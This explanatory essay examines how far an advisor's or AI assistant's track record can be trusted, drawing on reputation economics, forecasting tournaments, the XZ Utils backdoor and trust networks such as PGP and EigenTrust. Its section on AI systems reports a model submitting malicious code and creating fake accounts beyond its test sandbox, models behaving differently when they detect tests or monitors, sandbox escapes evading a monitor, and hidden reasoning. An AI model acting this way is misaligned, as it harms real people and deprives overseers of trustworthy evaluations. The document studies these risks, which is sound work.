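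Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods, but called all such estimates in the essay "very made-up numbers". Assistants that are useful in daily life are now common. It is harder to establish whether users trust them too much on everything else, for the same reason that users can't check the answers themselves.

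Nobody in this scenario has to intend to deceive. In the future that Barnes thought most likely, developers improve assistants using feedback from users. On contentious subjects, users react best to strong arguments for what they already think and weak versions of the opposing ones, so the assistants learn to supply both. Where users can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, the same training makes the assistants more accurate. An assistant could then be right 99% of the time about trains and 60% of the time about politics. Ruth's score for it would stay near 0.99 however many trains she caught, and its agreement with her on politics would raise her trust further, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model.

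She could pay an expert to check some of the harder answers. The expert would have to pick them at random, since the assistant is most likely to be right on the answers that are easiest to check. If thirty such answers were all correct, the error rate could still be about 10%, but she would learn more about the assistant's reliability on politics than she would from checking a thousand train times. This won't work for questions on which experts disagree or whose answers won't be known for twenty years.

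### A new model under an old name

Ruth has used her assistant for three years, but it may not have been the same model throughout. A company can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and most users couldn't tell how much of the old record still applies. Jøsang and Ismail worried about dishonest sellers who change their names to escape a bad record. When a product keeps its name, the opposite can happen, and users may credit a new model with the good record of the one it replaced.

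One response is to treat an update as a large amount of forgetting. If Ruth gives 300 correct statements a tenth of their previous weight, the score falls from 0.997 to 31/32, about 0.97, and the error rate that she can't rule out rises from 1% to 10%. The right fraction depends on how similar the old and new models are, which she can't see. People and institutions change too, but a newspaper that keeps its title rarely replaces most of its reporters overnight.

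AI models can establish a track record faster than doctors or newspapers can. Anyone with access to a new model can ask it a thousand questions in an afternoon, and the results will be useful to everyone who uses that model in the same way. A new doctor needs years to build a comparable record. But this test covers only questions that already have answers, and some of those answers may have been in the model's training data.

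### Having software keep the record

Few people will keep a record of what their newspapers and politicians have told them. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (December 2025) describes a browser tool that would do it for them. The software compiles a public figure's past statements, then takes a sample of specific claims, dates them and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model scores each one, checking whether factual claims agree with primary sources, predictions came true, and the person kept promises on time. The tool combines the scores into a separate rating for each type of claim, and can show that someone is reliable on one topic but overpromises on another. Users can see how it arrived at a rating and adjust the method.

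Forethought considers assessing a person's track record more or less feasible with current technology. Checking one claim might take thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and a useful record might need hundreds to tens of thousands of claims. The estimated cost per person ranges from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. Hundreds of dollars is a lot for one reader to pay, but very little per reader if thousands use the same assessment.

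Many statements are too vague to be right or wrong. Forethought's best guess is that a tool should score each plausible interpretation and take a weighted average. Suppose a minister promises to "fix" hospital waiting times, and they then fall by a tenth. If the tool gives 30% weight to "fix" meaning any improvement and 70% to it meaning that the problem goes away, the promise scores 0.3. This seems reasonable, although someone still has to choose the weights.

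Where the truth is in dispute, Forethought suggests marking the claim as controversial or letting users name the sources they trust. If users name their own sources, those with false beliefs will tend to choose sources that share those beliefs. The tool will then give accurate speakers bad ratings, which will seem more authoritative because they are numbers. Marking claims as controversial is safer, but it leaves the record blank on the subjects where people most want help.

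People would also try to look good without being informative, by saying only safe things or deleting predictions that turned out wrong. Forethought would therefore track who makes interesting claims and who deletes old ones. It expects more trouble from the risk of lawsuits and from getting people to care about the ratings and trust them, especially since unreliable figures would have a strong incentive to attack the tool or set up a rival.

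Forethought proposes a test for AI systems that can work even when nobody knows the right answer. A tester asks an AI the same question twice, changing only which company or ideology the position belongs to. If an assistant approves of a pension product when the assistant's own maker sells it but disapproves when a competitor sells the same product, Ruth can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about pensions. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because an assistant can be wrong in the same way both times.

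### What a well-kept record looks like

An advisor can build a good track record by making only safe statements. This problem is easier to solve when everyone has to answer the same questions. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that even a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The only way to tell whether a record is impressive is to compare forecasters with one another. The forecasting platform Metaculus does this in *FutureEval*, a project that tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet.

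Metaculus specifies in advance what will count as a yes or a no, and asks forecasters for probabilities. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance isn't simply wrong if the day stays dry, so counting right and wrong answers isn't enough. One common alternative is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. For this forecast, the penalty is 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. Forecasters get the best Brier scores on average by stating the probabilities they believe. Metaculus has its own scoring system, which rates forecasters relative to one another.

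*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), an analysis for Metaculus, covers a spring 2026 tournament in which 173 bots forecast the answers to 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. The organizers combined the ten best bots into one team and the professionals into another. On a scale where 0 means a tie and negative numbers mean that the professionals did better, the bot team scored −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025.

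The gap was smaller still in the summer, when the bots scored −0.26. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) could not distinguish this score from a tie, although four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a larger group of advisors isn't always better.

These results are about as good as a track record gets, and they show that AI systems can forecast public events about as well as professionals. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also handled short records sensibly by ranking bots by total score. One bot had an average high enough for the top five but finished 41st because it had answered only 51 questions. In the analysis, the bots did slightly better than the professionals on the 21 questions with numerical answers and worse on the 9 multiple-choice ones, but these are too few to support firm conclusions.

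Ruth would still have trouble using the results to judge her own assistant. Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt. The bot using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points, while the one using the later GPT-5.2, at the same high reasoning setting, averaged 8.6. The margins of error overlap, so GPT-5.2 may be no worse, but nobody could have assumed it would be better because it was newer. The GPT-5.1 bot was the only one of the 65 to reach the top 20 in the full tournament. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several search tools before each forecast and combined the results of multiple runs, so Ruth's assistant could use the same models and still forecast much worse.

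## Why might a manipulator tell the truth for years?

The developers in the Metaculus tournaments wanted their bots to forecast as well as possible. A manipulator also wants good results, but only until deceiving someone is more useful. Telling the truth now so that a later lie will be believed is called strategic honesty. It can make a long track record almost useless as evidence of good intentions.

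Suppose Ruth thinks that nine in ten advisors of a certain kind are honest. Her alignment probability, the chance that such an advisor reports truthfully and isn't working against her, is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. She checks 50 statements by one of them, and all are true. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds by how much more likely an honest advisor was to produce this record than a manipulator was. Assume for now that honest advisors are never wrong. If manipulators lie in 10% of the statements she checks, a manipulator has a 0.9^50 chance, or about 0.5%, of telling the truth in all 50. The record then multiplies her odds by 194, to about 1,750 to 1.

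If manipulators lie in only 1% of checked statements, the same record of 50 true statements raises the odds that the advisor is honest from 9 to 1 to just 15 to 1. If they never lie when she can check, the odds stay at 9 to 1 no matter how many statements she checks.

A perfect record can even count against an advisor, though few people would think to treat it that way. Suppose honest advisors are wrong 2% of the time, while manipulators have better information and never make a mistake that Ruth could catch. An honest advisor would have only a 36% chance of being right 50 times out of 50, so Ruth's odds that her advisor is honest should fall to 3.3 to 1.

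How much Ruth can rely on an advisor's track record depends on how often manipulators lie when someone can check, and she can't learn that from the record itself. Economists have studied this by asking when a manipulator would gain from lying.

### The price of being believed

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) grew partly out of a puzzle about threats. The economist Reinhard Selten imagined a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market, so it has no reason to fight in the last town. Everyone can foresee this, so a fight in the next-to-last town wouldn't scare anyone off, and the same reasoning applies back to the first town. The 1982 paper added a small doubt about what the store stands to gain. If competitors can't rule out that the store likes fighting, even a store that doesn't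 can profit from fighting early on.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who doesn't know whether her advisor is a friend, who shares her interests, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what she wants. She acts on the advice, finds out whether it was true, and then asks another question, and some questions matter much more than others. An enemy tells the truth while the stakes are low, because a lie would throw away credibility for a small gain. Once the stakes are high enough, the enemy deceives her, and she never believes the enemy again.

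Suppose a manipulator earns 1 in each period that Ruth trusts them, and values each period at 0.95 times the one before, either from impatience or because the relationship might end. Staying honest is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + ... = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If a single lie ends the relationship, the manipulator gains from lying only if the lie is worth more than 20.

Suppose someone secretly controls Ruth's assistant, and her trust in it is worth $50 a month to them. At the same discount rate, staying honest is worth $1,000. A 3% commission on her $400,000 pension would bring in $12,000. The manipulator would turn down the commission only if they valued a dollar next month at more than 0.995 times a dollar this month.

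The prospect of a large betrayal also makes a manipulator more honest in smaller matters. Suppose each period brings a 1% chance of an opportunity worth 100. A manipulator who waits for it values Ruth's trust at about 33 instead of 20, and so will pass up a betrayal worth 25 that would otherwise have been tempting. On average, Ruth would get 99 periods of truthful advice before the betrayal. An advisor who resists several moderate temptations may therefore be honest, or may be waiting for a larger opportunity.

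Ruth benefits from those 99 periods of honest advice. In Sobel's theory, an enemy becomes credible only by being useful, and a listener can still benefit overall if the final lie doesn't do too much harm. But if the assistant's advice has saved Ruth $50 a month for three years, the $1,800 she has gained would not make up for losing her pension.

### Lies that look like mistakes

Sobel assumes the advisor always knows the truth, so a false statement exposes an enemy at once. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque dropped that assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992). They considered company insiders, financial journalists and market gurus who have real but imperfect information and can profit by misleading investors. When a tip is wrong, investors can't tell whether it was a lie or an honest mistake, so a dishonest tipster can deceive them repeatedly.

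Suppose an honest tipster is right 80% of the time. A dishonest one has equally good information but reverses one tip in ten, so it is right 74% of the time. An investor who starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the tipster is honest should lower them only to 6.9 to 1 after a wrong tip, and four correct tips would then raise them above 9 to 1 again. If the tipster is dishonest, it would take about 200 checked tips, on average, to bring the odds down to even. AI assistants make many honest mistakes, which would make a dishonest one similarly hard to detect.

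### When honest advisors shade the truth

Concern for reputation can also distort what honest advisors say, as Stephen Morris showed in *Political Correctness* (2001). He assumes that advisors have imperfect information, that some are biased in a direction the listener knows, and that the advisor wants to be believed on a later decision.

Suppose biased accountants always recommend pension transfers, while honest ones recommend them half the time. If Ruth starts with odds of 9 to 1 that her accountant is honest, a recommendation to transfer lowers them to 4.5 to 1. If the accountant advises against it, she can be sure the accountant is honest. An honest accountant who cares about Ruth and wants her to listen next year on something more important therefore has a reason to advise against a transfer even when it would be right for her. Morris found that if the later decision matters enough,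 the advice given now may contain no information.

*Bad Reputation* (2003), by Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, describes a case where concern for reputation hurts everyone. An honest mechanic replaces an engine only when the car needs it, and a bad mechanic replaces every engine. Each customer comes once, sees what the mechanic did to earlier cars but not what those cars needed, and can go elsewhere. If half of all cars need a new engine, every replacement halves the odds that the mechanic is honest. Four necessary replacements in a row would bring odds of 9 to 1 below even. An honest mechanic about to lose all customers will be tempted to do a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine. Customers foresee this and leave even sooner. The more the mechanic cares about future business, the closer everyone's benefit gets to zero.

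The result depends heavily on customers who come only once. Someone who expects to return can risk one unnecessary engine replacement to find out who is honest. Ruth is in a similar position, having seen the same doctor for many years. Both papers still give her a reason not to drop people from her list at the first sign of bias, because honest advisors would then learn to recommend whatever looked least suspicious.

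### The XZ Utils attack

Probably the best-documented example of strategic honesty is the attack on XZ Utils, a free set of file-compression tools used in many Linux systems. Lasse Collin had maintained it without pay for more than a decade when someone using the name Jia Tan began to help him in 2021. Most of the dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
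|---|---|
| October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change to the project's mailing list. |
| February 2022 | Collin accepts one of Tan's changes. |
| April to June 2022 | Two people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain about slow progress and urge Collin to hand over control. He answers that he has long-term mental health problems and that the project is an unpaid hobby. On June 29 he writes that Tan is practically a co-maintainer already. |
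| November to December 2022 | Collin lists Tan as a maintainer, and Tan begins adding changes without going through him. |
| March 2023 | Tan publishes a release and redirects reports from a Google bug-finding service to an address of their own. |
| June 2023 | Someone calling himself Hans Jansen contributes a speed improvement that the backdoor later relies on. |
| February 23–24, 2024 | Tan hides the backdoor in files meant for testing and publishes version 5.6.0. |
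| March 2024 | A debugging tool reports errors that come from the backdoor. Tan disguises the repair as routine work and publishes version 5.6.1. Jansen and other new accounts ask the Linux distribution Debian to adopt it. |
| March 28–29, 2024 | Andres Freund finds the backdoor, warns Linux distributors and then the public. |

The backdoor would have let anyone with a secret key run commands on an affected machine without logging in. Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found it because remote logins on his test machines were using too much processor time. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), he reported that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored version and 0.3 seconds without it. He added that he wasn't a security researcher. By then, the backdoored versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux.

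Tan's track record gave little warning. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) counts eight malicious changes, all from 2024. defected's *The XZ Utils backdoor*, the documentation for a code-analysis tool, lists 449 changes under Tan's name. If each of the other 441 counts as one correct statement, the beta formula gives Tan a score of 0.998. Much of this work was on documentation and translations, which took less effort than writing code and attracted less scrutiny.

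Looking for odd behavior might not have helped much either. The defected tool flags contributors as suspicious if their changes come from shifting time zones, which might mean that someone is faking a location. It flags Tan, with 14 shifts, but also Collin, with 36.

The timing fits Sobel's theory well. Tan could change the project's code directly from 2022 but planted no backdoor for more than a year, then acted shortly before new releases of two major Linux distributions. However, Tan's good record was only part of what won Collin's trust. Collin was also overworked and unwell, and the people pressing him to accept help were probably false identities run by the attacker. This is also a single case, discovered through luck and one developer's curiosity, and nobody knows how many similar attempts have succeeded.

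Writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, Collin explains that Tan had access only to what was on the hosting service GitHub, never to the project's main website or the code stored there. After the attack, Collin could move the project back to addresses that Tan had never controlled.

Przymus and Durieux expect language models to make this kind of patience easier. Software could spend two years befriending a thousand maintainers, which a person can't easily do. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The task should have stayed inside a simulated network, but the model had internet access. Mythos 5 didn't try to earn trust over years,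 but it used the same kind of pressure that had helped Tan. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI found no real-world harm.

### AI systems that suspect a test

A manipulator in Sobel's model behaves well on questions that don't matter much. An AI system could produce an equally misleading record by behaving well whenever someone seems to be testing it. Current models often detect tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never detecting them to nearly matching American models within a few months.

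In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI warned that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently when they are monitored.

One of AISI's experiments tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what software can do. A monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused to try in 64% of runs. When it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that needed the most complicated steps. The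 experiment measured how well a model could avoid a monitor, not whether it would do so unprompted to deceive someone.

A model's written reasoning can help testers work out why it behaved well, but models are increasingly able to reason without writing it down. In AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without showing any steps. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

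A small experiment shows how a test can mislead. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a researcher tempted two Claude models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.1 took it in 57% of runs, and in 53% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For Fable 5.2, the same statement cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The researcher calls the result very tentative, and it comes from a single, rather obvious trap. But anyone who saw only the runs with the added statement would have underestimated Fable 5.2's rate without it almost fivefold.

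Other results go the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made it do much better if the description was right and much worse if it was wrong. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other* describes a similar finding from Google DeepMind, that Gemini acted less ethically when it took an artificial scenario for a puzzle or a hacking exercise.

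*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it reran the test from the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend counting bad behavior as important evidence even if a model seems to think that nothing around it is real. Newer models behave better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models notice the test.

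None of these findings shows a model earning trust to exploit it later. A driver who slows down near a police car may only want to avoid a fine. Evidence of a plan to deceive would have to show that a model behaves well because doing so will give it a better opportunity later. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the published numbers fall far short of this. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts showed signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little or nothing about whether the choices got better or worse.

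*Models probably should not know so much about how we train* (Cam, 2026) mentions perhaps the closest thing to strategic honesty so far. The evaluation group Apollo found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, reasoned without prompting about how its present actions could affect its future behavior through training. A model planning to deceive its users later would need this kind of reasoning, but a model with no such plan might need it too.

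For someone deciding how much to trust a record, motive matters less than it may seem to, because the odds calculation depends only on whether behavior is the same when nobody is checking. An assistant that gets careless whenever nobody seems to be measuring it will build the same misleading record as one that plans to deceive, and Ruth could lose her pension by trusting either.

### Making betrayal a bad bargain

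Ruth could vary the stakes, or split a large decision into smaller ones. If she moves her pension in 20 monthly parts of $20,000, a 3% commission on each part is worth $600, which is less than the $1,000 that her trust is worth to the manipulator. But this protects her only if she would notice a bad investment before the next payment, and problems with a pension usually take longer than a month to show.

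Raising the stakes gradually has a different weakness. A manipulator who expects bigger decisions later has a good reason to stay honest until they come, so however carefully Ruth works up to the largest decision, she is still vulnerable when she makes it.

Ruth could also check statements at random, including some that are hard to check. If her advisor can't predict which ones she will pick, lies will be as common among the checked statements as among the rest. Fifty true statements would then be much stronger evidence of honesty than when the advisor knows what she can check. Random checks are a weaker deterrent, though. In the example where trust is worth 20, an advisor caught lying loses the 19 still to come. If Ruth checks one statement in ten, the expected loss from a lie is only 1.9, so the advisor still benefits from any lie that gains more than that.

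Researchers have proposed ways to make checks on AI systems harder to predict. Cam suggests keeping details of tests and monitoring out of the text that models learn from, but says the case for this still rests largely on intuition. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real use look more like a test, so that a hostile model that waits until it is sure its actions are real might never act. The July incident is a serious objection to this proposal. Mythos 5 attacked real people after reasoning that they were simulated, so doubt about what is real may encourage some models to act instead of restraining them.

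Even a manipulator who expects no checks has to avoid saying things the listener already knows to be false. In *The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion*, Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026) build a formal model around a historian's rule for reading the boasts of Assyrian kings. The kings exaggerated but couldn't invent whole campaigns, so the historian asks how little a king could have done and still made the claim. If an assistant tells Ruth that a fund has beaten its rivals, she can ask the same question, and the answer may be one good year against badly chosen rivals. The rule works on exaggeration but not on a complete invention that she can't contradict.

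Penalties that outlast the relationship can deter a final betrayal, when the advisor has no more business to lose. Suppose the betrayal is worth 100 and Ruth is certain to discover it. Her trust is worth 20 to the advisor, so a further penalty of more than 80 would make honesty the better choice. If she has only a one in ten chance of finding out, the penalty has to be more than 980. An accountant can lose a license and a career, which may well be enough. Tan lost very little, because GitHub could suspend only the account, not the person behind it. GitHub also suspended Collin for several days, and he had a real name and many years of work to lose.

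Reputation systems can include such penalties. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) proposes a design in which people lose reputation faster than they gain it, and rewards for judging a paper stay locked until slower evidence, such as citations, comes in. Prost notes that harsh losses encourage people to abandon a damaged identity and start again, so new identities must also be hard to obtain. In simulations, the system could rarely settle whether a criticism was justified, because the evidence was seldom available. Deposits and legal liability have the same problem if nobody can establish that the advice was bad.

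A hostile AI model could gain by cheating all its users at once, even if cheating one would be foolish. The company behind an AI assistant seems to have much more to lose than an accountant does, because one publicized betrayal could drive away millions of users. If a million users each provide trust worth 20, cheating one of them for 100 would put 20 million at risk. But cheating all of them on the same day would bring in 100 million, five times what their trust is worth, which is the same ratio as with Ruth alone. A fine large enough to deter the company might also do nothing to deter a model pursuing its own aim.

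## Can trust be passed along a network?

Ruth can't spend years testing every new source, so she often relies on chains of recommendations, like the one that led from her doctor to a physiotherapist. Since the early 1990s, programmers have tried to turn this habit into rules that software can apply to thousands of people.

### Signing keys

The best-known early attempt is part of PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), an email encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991. Each user keeps a private key secret and shares a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user and check the user's signature. In *PGP User's Guide Volume I*, Zimmermann (1994) promised that users could communicate securely with people they had never met, without first exchanging keys over a secure channel. But anyone can attach any name to a key, as *The PGP Trust Model* points out. If Ruth downloads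 a key with her surgeon's name on it, an impostor may have made it.

PGP users deal with this by signing one another's keys. Someone who signs the surgeon's key vouches that it belongs to the surgeon. Ruth tells her software how far she trusts each signer to check ownership carefully, and the software works out which keys to accept. The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* describes a common default, under which a key counts as valid if it has one signature from a fully trusted person or three from partly trusted people. The chain of signatures leading back to Ruth can usually have no more than five steps.

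This "web of trust" needs no central authority, whereas secure websites prove their identity through a handful of organizations that everyone's software trusts. According to Sequoia PGP's *OpenPGP Web of Trust* (2022), a draft technical standard, the web of trust was meant for grassroots activists who may not want to rely on a central authority. Each user chooses whom to trust at the start, so two people can reach different conclusions about the same key.

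Requiring three signatures helps only if the signers make mistakes independently. Suppose each partly trusted signer would approve a false key one time in ten. If they check independently, all three will approve it one time in a thousand. If the second and third sign because they saw the first signature, the risk is still one in ten. The three signatures may also not come from three people. *How to find and verify a trust path?* (Jägenstedt, 2013) quotes a warning from the OpenPGP expert Daniel Kahn Gillmor that one person can hold many keys.

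A signature on a key is evidence of the owner's identity, but not of their honesty or judgment. If Ruth's doctor signs the surgeon's key, Ruth can be fairly sure that the surgeon's emails come from the surgeon, but not that the surgeon operates well or tells the truth. A manipulator who writes under their own name can have a valid key. A valid key for Jia Tan, who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, would have shown only that the releases came from the same Jia Tan as before. O'Reilly's *Trust, Validity, and Authority* says that most people confuse a key's validity with trust, and that even experts sometimes do.

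It can also be hard to know what a signer checked. KDE's *OpenPGP For Advanced Users* recommends that all active participants in the web of trust publish a policy on how they verify keys, but adds that almost nobody has one.

OpenPGP, the open standard that grew out of PGP, came into wide use, but Packt Hub reported in 2019 that its main use was checking that Linux software packages were genuine, usually with a free program called GnuPG. Many people therefore depended on OpenPGP without ever signing a key, and vouching between individuals remained largely a habit of enthusiasts.

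The public servers that stored their keys let anyone add a signature to anyone else's key, and they never deleted signatures. Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) reports that in late June 2019, unknown attackers added so many junk signatures to the keys of Gillmor and another expert, Robert J. Hansen, that a copy of GnuPG that imported either key would probably stop working.

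Hansen (2019), in *SKS Keyserver Network Under Attack*, expected that people who had installed GnuPG and forgotten about it would eventually import a poisoned key, perhaps the next day or in five years. To them, the program would seem to have broken. There was no quick repair, although Hansen wrote that the developers had spent the previous ten years studying the servers' problems thoroughly.

The attackers didn't need anyone to trust them. Their signatures didn't make any false key valid, but the software had to process every one before it could tell that most were worthless. A network that accepts recommendations from everyone can fail because it receives too many, even if its rules for weighing them are sound.

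### EigenTrust

PGP helps people decide whether a key is genuine. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003) wanted to measure how well people behave on file-sharing networks, where malicious members answered requests with fake or damaged files. They preferred to identify these members rather than the bad files, because one member could produce an almost unlimited number of them. This is also a good argument for filtering AI persuasion by source.

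EigenTrust starts with each member's own experience. Member i counts the good downloads from member j and subtracts the bad ones, which gives a rating s_ij. The algorithm changes negative ratings to zero and divides the rest by their total:

c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_j max(s_ij, 0)

Each member's ratings add up to 1, so nobody can gain influence by giving enormous ratings. But a member who sent ten bad files gets the same rating of zero as a stranger.

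The ratings form a matrix C, with one row for each member who gives ratings and one column for each member who receives them. To learn about member k, member i can ask everyone they have rated and weight the answers by those ratings, which gives Σ_j c_ij c_jk. They can then ask the friends of those friends, and so on. The algorithm does this for the whole network by repeating one step until the scores stop changing:

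t = (1 − a) C^T t + a p

Here t is the list of everyone's scores, and C^T is C with its rows and columns swapped. The list p divides a total of 1 among a few members trusted from the start, such as the network's designers. In each round, members pass on a share 1 − a of all trust according to their ratings, and the remaining share a goes to the members in p.

Suppose a network has four members, and its designers trust only Ann at the start. Ann has received nine good files and one bad one from Ben, and three good files and one bad one from Carl. She rates each of them by subtracting bad files from good, which gives Ben 8 and Carl 2, or 0.8 and 0.2 after dividing by the total of 10. Ben has rated only Ann. Carl and Dora are working together and have rated only each other.

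| Who gives the rating | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carl | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dora | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a is 0.2 and Ann starts with all the trust. In the first round, she passes on 0.8 of it. Ben gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and Carl gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The other 0.2 returns to Ann.

| Round | Ann | Ben | Carl | Dora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
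| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Final | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |

Carl and Dora get a third of all the trust, although Ann gave Carl only a fifth of hers and no honest member rated Dora. Trust that reaches the pair goes back and forth between them until it returns to Ann. If a were zero, it would never return, and they would eventually hold all of it. If a were 0.5, they would hold only 0.125, but Ann would have 0.625, and the scores would reflect little more than the designers' original choice. Adding more false members would only split the pair's third among more accounts. If Ann had never rated Carl, both would score zero.

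In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust worked well against members who always sent bad files and rated one another highly. When such members made up 40% of the network, EigenTrust cut the share of bad downloads from about 87% to about 10%, and much of that 10% came from honest members' mistakes. The result depended on the members trusted from the start, and Kamvar and colleagues warn that none of those members must belong to the malicious group.

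High scores also led to even higher scores. When everyone downloaded from the highest-scoring member who had the file, one member came to supply nearly everyone. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had members choose a supplier at random, with probability proportional to its score, and added a 10% chance of trying someone whose score was zero. Otherwise, newcomers might never have been able to prove themselves.

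### Advogato

Levien and Aiken (1998), in *Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification*, treated trust more like water flowing through pipes of limited width. Raph Levien later used this idea on Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999. Members certified one another as Apprentice, Journeyer or Master, and the site calculated who had earned each level. C2 Wiki's *Advogato Trust Metric* names the four members from whom all trust flowed, including Levien.

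Each member's capacity depended on their distance from the starting point: 800 at the start, 200 one or two steps away, 50 three steps away, and less beyond that. An accepted member used up one unit and could pass on the rest. If someone with a capacity of 50 certified an attacker, at most 49 of the attacker's accounts could get in that way, however many the attacker had created. Advogato's yes-or-no result was better suited to deciding who could post on the front page than EigenTrust's graded scores, which are useful for ranking.

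Both systems divide up a limited amount of trust. Levien (2004), in *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, argues that methods evaluating each account separately can't resist attack well, because whatever gets one false account accepted will work for any number of others. *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models* describes trust calculations that fail after an attacker steals a single member's private key. Advogato had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam or trolling, which Levien considered strong anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

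In *A comparison of two trust metrics*, Ruderman (2004) found a gap in the proof behind it. Suppose an attacker deceives one important member with a capacity of 400 and 400 marginal members with a capacity of 1 each. The proof seems to allow the attacker at most 399 false accounts. But the attacker can have the important member certify one false account, then use that account to certify the 400 marginal members. This moves the marginal members closer to the starting point, which raises their capacities to 25 each and the limit on false accounts to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

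A reader objected that an attacker might be able to win certifications only for their own accounts. Ruderman replied in *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that the attacker could get around this by going through a false account, with at most four times the effort, and the reader agreed.

PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages and a close relative of EigenTrust, doesn't have this weakness. Ruderman proved that an attacker's total score can't exceed a fixed multiple of the score the deceived pages had before the attack. With a common setting, the multiple is about 5.7.

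Advogato's members caused a problem that no calculation could fix. Someone opened a fake account called "rms", the initials of Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, and 288 users certified it as a Master, the fourth-highest number on the site. One of them was fairly sure the account wasn't Stallman's but certified it anyway, because Stallman deserved the credit. These users were right about Stallman's merits, but they hadn't checked whose account it was. PGP's signers check identity but not merit, and Ruth needs both checked before she can act on a recommendation.

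### Trusting someone's judgment of others

EigenTrust assumes that members who are honest about files are probably honest about other members. Kamvar and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. In one simulation, some malicious members acted as spies, sending only good files but giving all their trust to partners who sent only bad ones. By supplying 500 good files, the group got about 5,000 bad files downloaded, twice as many as when each malicious member sent a mixture. Checking the spies' own files could not expose them, because those files were always good.

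Checking their recommendations would have exposed them quickly. This suggests Ruth should keep a separate record of how each source's recommendations turn out. Suppose her sister has recommended eight tradespeople, and five did good work. The sister's recommendations score 6/10 by the beta formula, even if everything she has ever said about herself was true.

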